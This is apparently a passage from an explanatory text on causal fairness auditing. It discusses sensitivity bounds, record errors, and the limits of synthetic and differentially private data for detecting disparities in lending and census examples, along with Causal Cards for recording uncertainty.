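The range first includes zero when Γ is about 1.7. So a hidden factor could explain away the whole effect only if one of its values were at least 1.7 times as common in one group as in the other and the factor almost completely determined income. Birthplace in the earlier example is more unevenly distributed than that, but it does not determine income by itself, so it needs a 50-point effect on income to do this.

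These bounds are on an average effect, whereas the earlier bounds were on one applicant's loss. A hidden cause of group and income also leaves Rule 2's 11.6-point gap and zero direct effect unchanged, because the rule uses neither the hidden cause nor the group.

Schröder and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with a hidden cause of both the protected attribute and the outcome. For an ordinary predictor, the bounds on the direct effect were 0.06 and 0.14, so hidden confounding of the assumed strength could not account for all of it. A predictor trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden causes still had a direct effect of 0.05 to 0.06, while one trained to keep the worst-case effect small had an effect of 0.00 to 0.01.

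They also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of inmates. The ordinary predictor predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the robust one predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in the survey, so this example shows how the method behaves but not that its bounds are right. The bounds are valid only if Γ is large enough, and choosing Γ requires knowledge of the subject.

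### Errors in the records

The records may also be wrong or incomplete. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied three such problems in 14 standard fairness datasets:

- *Proxy labels* record something other than the outcome of interest, such as performance reviews instead of the quality of someone's work.
- *Selection* leaves people out, as when a bank has repayment records only for those it lent to.
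- *Other policies* of the same organisation affect the outcome. A bank that charges one group higher interest makes its members more likely to default, and the default records then seem to justify approving fewer of them.

They found at least one of these problems in every dataset and all three in about 60 per cent. They then calculated how far each fairness measure could be from its true value. On the Adult data, they allowed up to 5 per cent of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5 per cent of the population to be missing. The violation of equal error rates could then be as large as the measure allows, so the original result was almost meaningless.

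Demographic parity was the most robust measure, partly because it does not use the recorded outcome, but people missing from the data can still affect it. If the lending tables covered only 95 per cent of each group and nothing were known about the rest, Rule 2's gap could range from 6.0 to 16.0 points, and its ratio from 0.76 to 0.90.

Stronger assumptions narrow these ranges but can mislead. In one COMPAS analysis, removing a single arrow from the graph was enough to determine the false negative rate exactly. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so the auditor can see which added assumptions produce the result.

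### What a synthetic audit can and cannot show

A synthetic audit can prove that a system fails under stated conditions. If Rule 1 gives two applications with the same age and income different chances of approval because of the applicant's group, that finding holds whatever the population looks like. The auditor can also test combinations that are too rare to appear in the lender's records, such as older women in a small ethnic group with high incomes and no credit history.

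A synthetic audit cannot estimate how many real people the system harms. That number depends on who applies, which may depend on past discrimination. Fawkes and colleagues point out that a firm's hiring can look fair among its applicants because women have learned not to apply.

It also can't detect paths that its author left out. Suppose the lender's form records the applicant's type of phone contract, and the system deducts 20 points from people with prepaid phones. 60 per cent of group 1 actually have prepaid phones, compared with 30 per cent of group 0. An auditor who sees no connection between phone contracts and ethnicity sets the rate at 45 per cent for both groups. The audit then finds a gap of 11.6 points, when the real gap is 17.6.

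A synthetic audit cannot show that a system is fair, because a pass applies only to the populations the auditor tried. One failure in a realistic population, however, is enough to show a problem.

### Synthetic stand-ins for real records

An auditor may receive synthetic data made from real records to protect people's privacy. Making this data can remove the disparities the auditor is looking for, so it is not necessarily safer to use than an invented population.

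In Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, the proposal is that an auditor should generate synthetic records and then delete the real ones. Their generator uses differential privacy, which means adding random noise so that no individual's record can have much influence on the result. They compared the gaps between men and women when the same classifiers made predictions for real and synthetic people:

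| Dataset and classifier | Gap, real data | Gap, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 19.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 17.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| COMPAS, random forest | 13.1 points | 8.1 points |

Yuan and Wang call the synthetic data a good approximation because the errors, averaged over six fairness measures, were below ten points for every classifier. This conclusion is wrong for demographic parity on the Adult data, where an audit using the synthetic data would miss almost all of a 19-point gap. Synthetic data can also overstate a gap. In the COMPAS data, the difference in false positive rates was 2.5 points for real people and 8.0 for synthetic ones.

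Part of the loss probably comes from the generator's structure, which links the variables in a tree and keeps only the strongest relations. In the lending example, a tree would keep the links between group and income and between age and income, but drop the one between group and age. Even without noise, this would shrink Rule 2's gap from 11.6 to 10.2 points. A tree would drop many more links from a census file. Yuan and Wang report that adding a direct link between the protected attribute and the outcome made the synthetic data more accurate.

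Quality can also differ between groups. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, generated synthetic versions of nearly 490,000 US census survey records, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. For each group, they measured the share of people who would have to move to different cells to make the synthetic two-way tables match the real ones, averaged over all pairs of variables:

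| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, strong privacy | 2.9% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| AIM, no privacy noise | 3.2% | 3.5% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| MST, strong privacy | 7.9% | 7.2% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| PrivBayes, strong privacy | 5.7% | 5.8% | 16.1% | 15.0% |

Every generator that Andrey and colleagues tested reproduced data on Black people less faithfully than data on white people. Privacy noise cannot be the only reason, since AIM had the same problem without it. In experiments on artificial data, they found that small groups were reproduced less faithfully because their statistics were less accurate, and groups with more complicated relations were reproduced less faithfully when the generator was too simple. The two effects added up. Fitting a separate model to each group often helped. With moderate privacy, it reduced AIM's error for Black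 men from 8.2 to 4.4 per cent, but the error for white men was only 1.4 per cent.

### Data with the arrows already cut

A publisher can also remove disparities deliberately. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) describes how to do this by cutting chosen links inside the generator. One approach replaces a person's protected attribute with a random value whenever the generator uses it to produce a later variable. The publisher can cut only the direct link to the outcome, all paths to it, or all paths except those through variables the publisher considers legitimate.

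They tried this on nine generators with the Adult and COMPAS data. In one family of generators, classifiers trained on the synthetic Adult data had an average gap of 15.9 points when tested on real people. Cutting every path reduced that gap to 2.5 points. Across all nine generators, cutting every path changed the average error in the two-way tables by only 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Golob and colleagues present this as an advantage because anyone who trains a model on the data gets the correction and cannot undo it. They did not test audits, but the same cut could hide bias from an auditor who treated the data as a model of the population. If the lender published records with the arrow from group to income cut, 60 per cent of applicants would still have high incomes, but Rule 2's gap would appear to be 3.6 points instead of 11.6.

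Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the change. The cut would alter the two-way table of group and income by 0.1, but a file with 15 columns has 105 pairs, so the average across all pairs would move by only about 0.001. The auditor should instead compare the most important relations, such as income by ethnic group, with an independent source.

A generator can also leave out links that nobody chose to remove. In 15 comparisons on the Adult data, the generators that build their own graph from noisy counts never included a direct link between the protected attribute and income. A publisher should therefore document any links it removed and which links the generator kept.

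### Recording what remains uncertain

Break-even values and bounds are of little use if they disappear from the summary that managers read. The Causal Cards that Zanna and colleagues proposed keep them attached to the finding. A card has six parts, which might look like this for Rule 2:

| Part of the card | Entry for Rule 2 |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Loan approval. Claim: the rule passes the four-fifths test |
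| Causal representation | Group and age affect income; income and age affect approval |
| Assumptions and omissions | Income difference of 20 points; 40% of group 1 older; region of birth not recorded |
| Stability | Verdict flips at an income difference of 23 points; survey interval is 14 to 26 |
| Status of the claim | Depends on the assumptions |
| Response | Collect better income data; monitor real approvals |

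A status applies to a single claim rather than to the whole audit. For example, the claim that Rule 2 never uses the applicant's group would have its own card, with the status "stable".

To show why this matters, Zanna and colleagues ran three search algorithms on the same Adult census data and looked for causal paths from protected attributes to income:

- PC, the algorithm on which PC-Stable is based, found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, through marital status and working hours among others.
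- GES, which adds and removes arrows to improve the fit, kept the direct arrow from sex but found no path from race.
- FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, left race, sex and age unresolved. The only path it could fully direct ran from marital status to income.

So a path can be present, absent or unresolved depending on the algorithm. An auditor who ran only GES could accurately report that it found no path from race to income among these variables. That result would not justify the claim that "race does not affect income", because the data omit inherited wealth, employer discrimination and much else. The demonstration does not show that the three graphs are equally credible, and the researchers do not claim it does.

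They have not yet tested whether managers read the cards or act on them. They also give no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include. Without one, an operator could add far-fetched alternatives to make every finding look uncertain, so the card should give reasons for including an alternative as well as for leaving one out.

Zanna and colleagues warn that institutions may emphasise uncertainty when it gives them a reason to delay. They argue that uncertainty about serious discrimination can justify precautions, and that failing to prove a system unfair does not make it fair. How much to do depends on how severe and reversible the harm would be.

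The lender could act before anyone knows the exact income difference. If it reduced the advantage of a high income from 40 to 30 points and raised every applicant's chance of approval by six points, it would still approve 59 per cent of applicants overall, but the ratio would rise from 0.82 to 0.86. The break-even income difference would rise from 23 to 32 points, above the survey's upper limit of 26. The lender would need to check how the change affected repayment.
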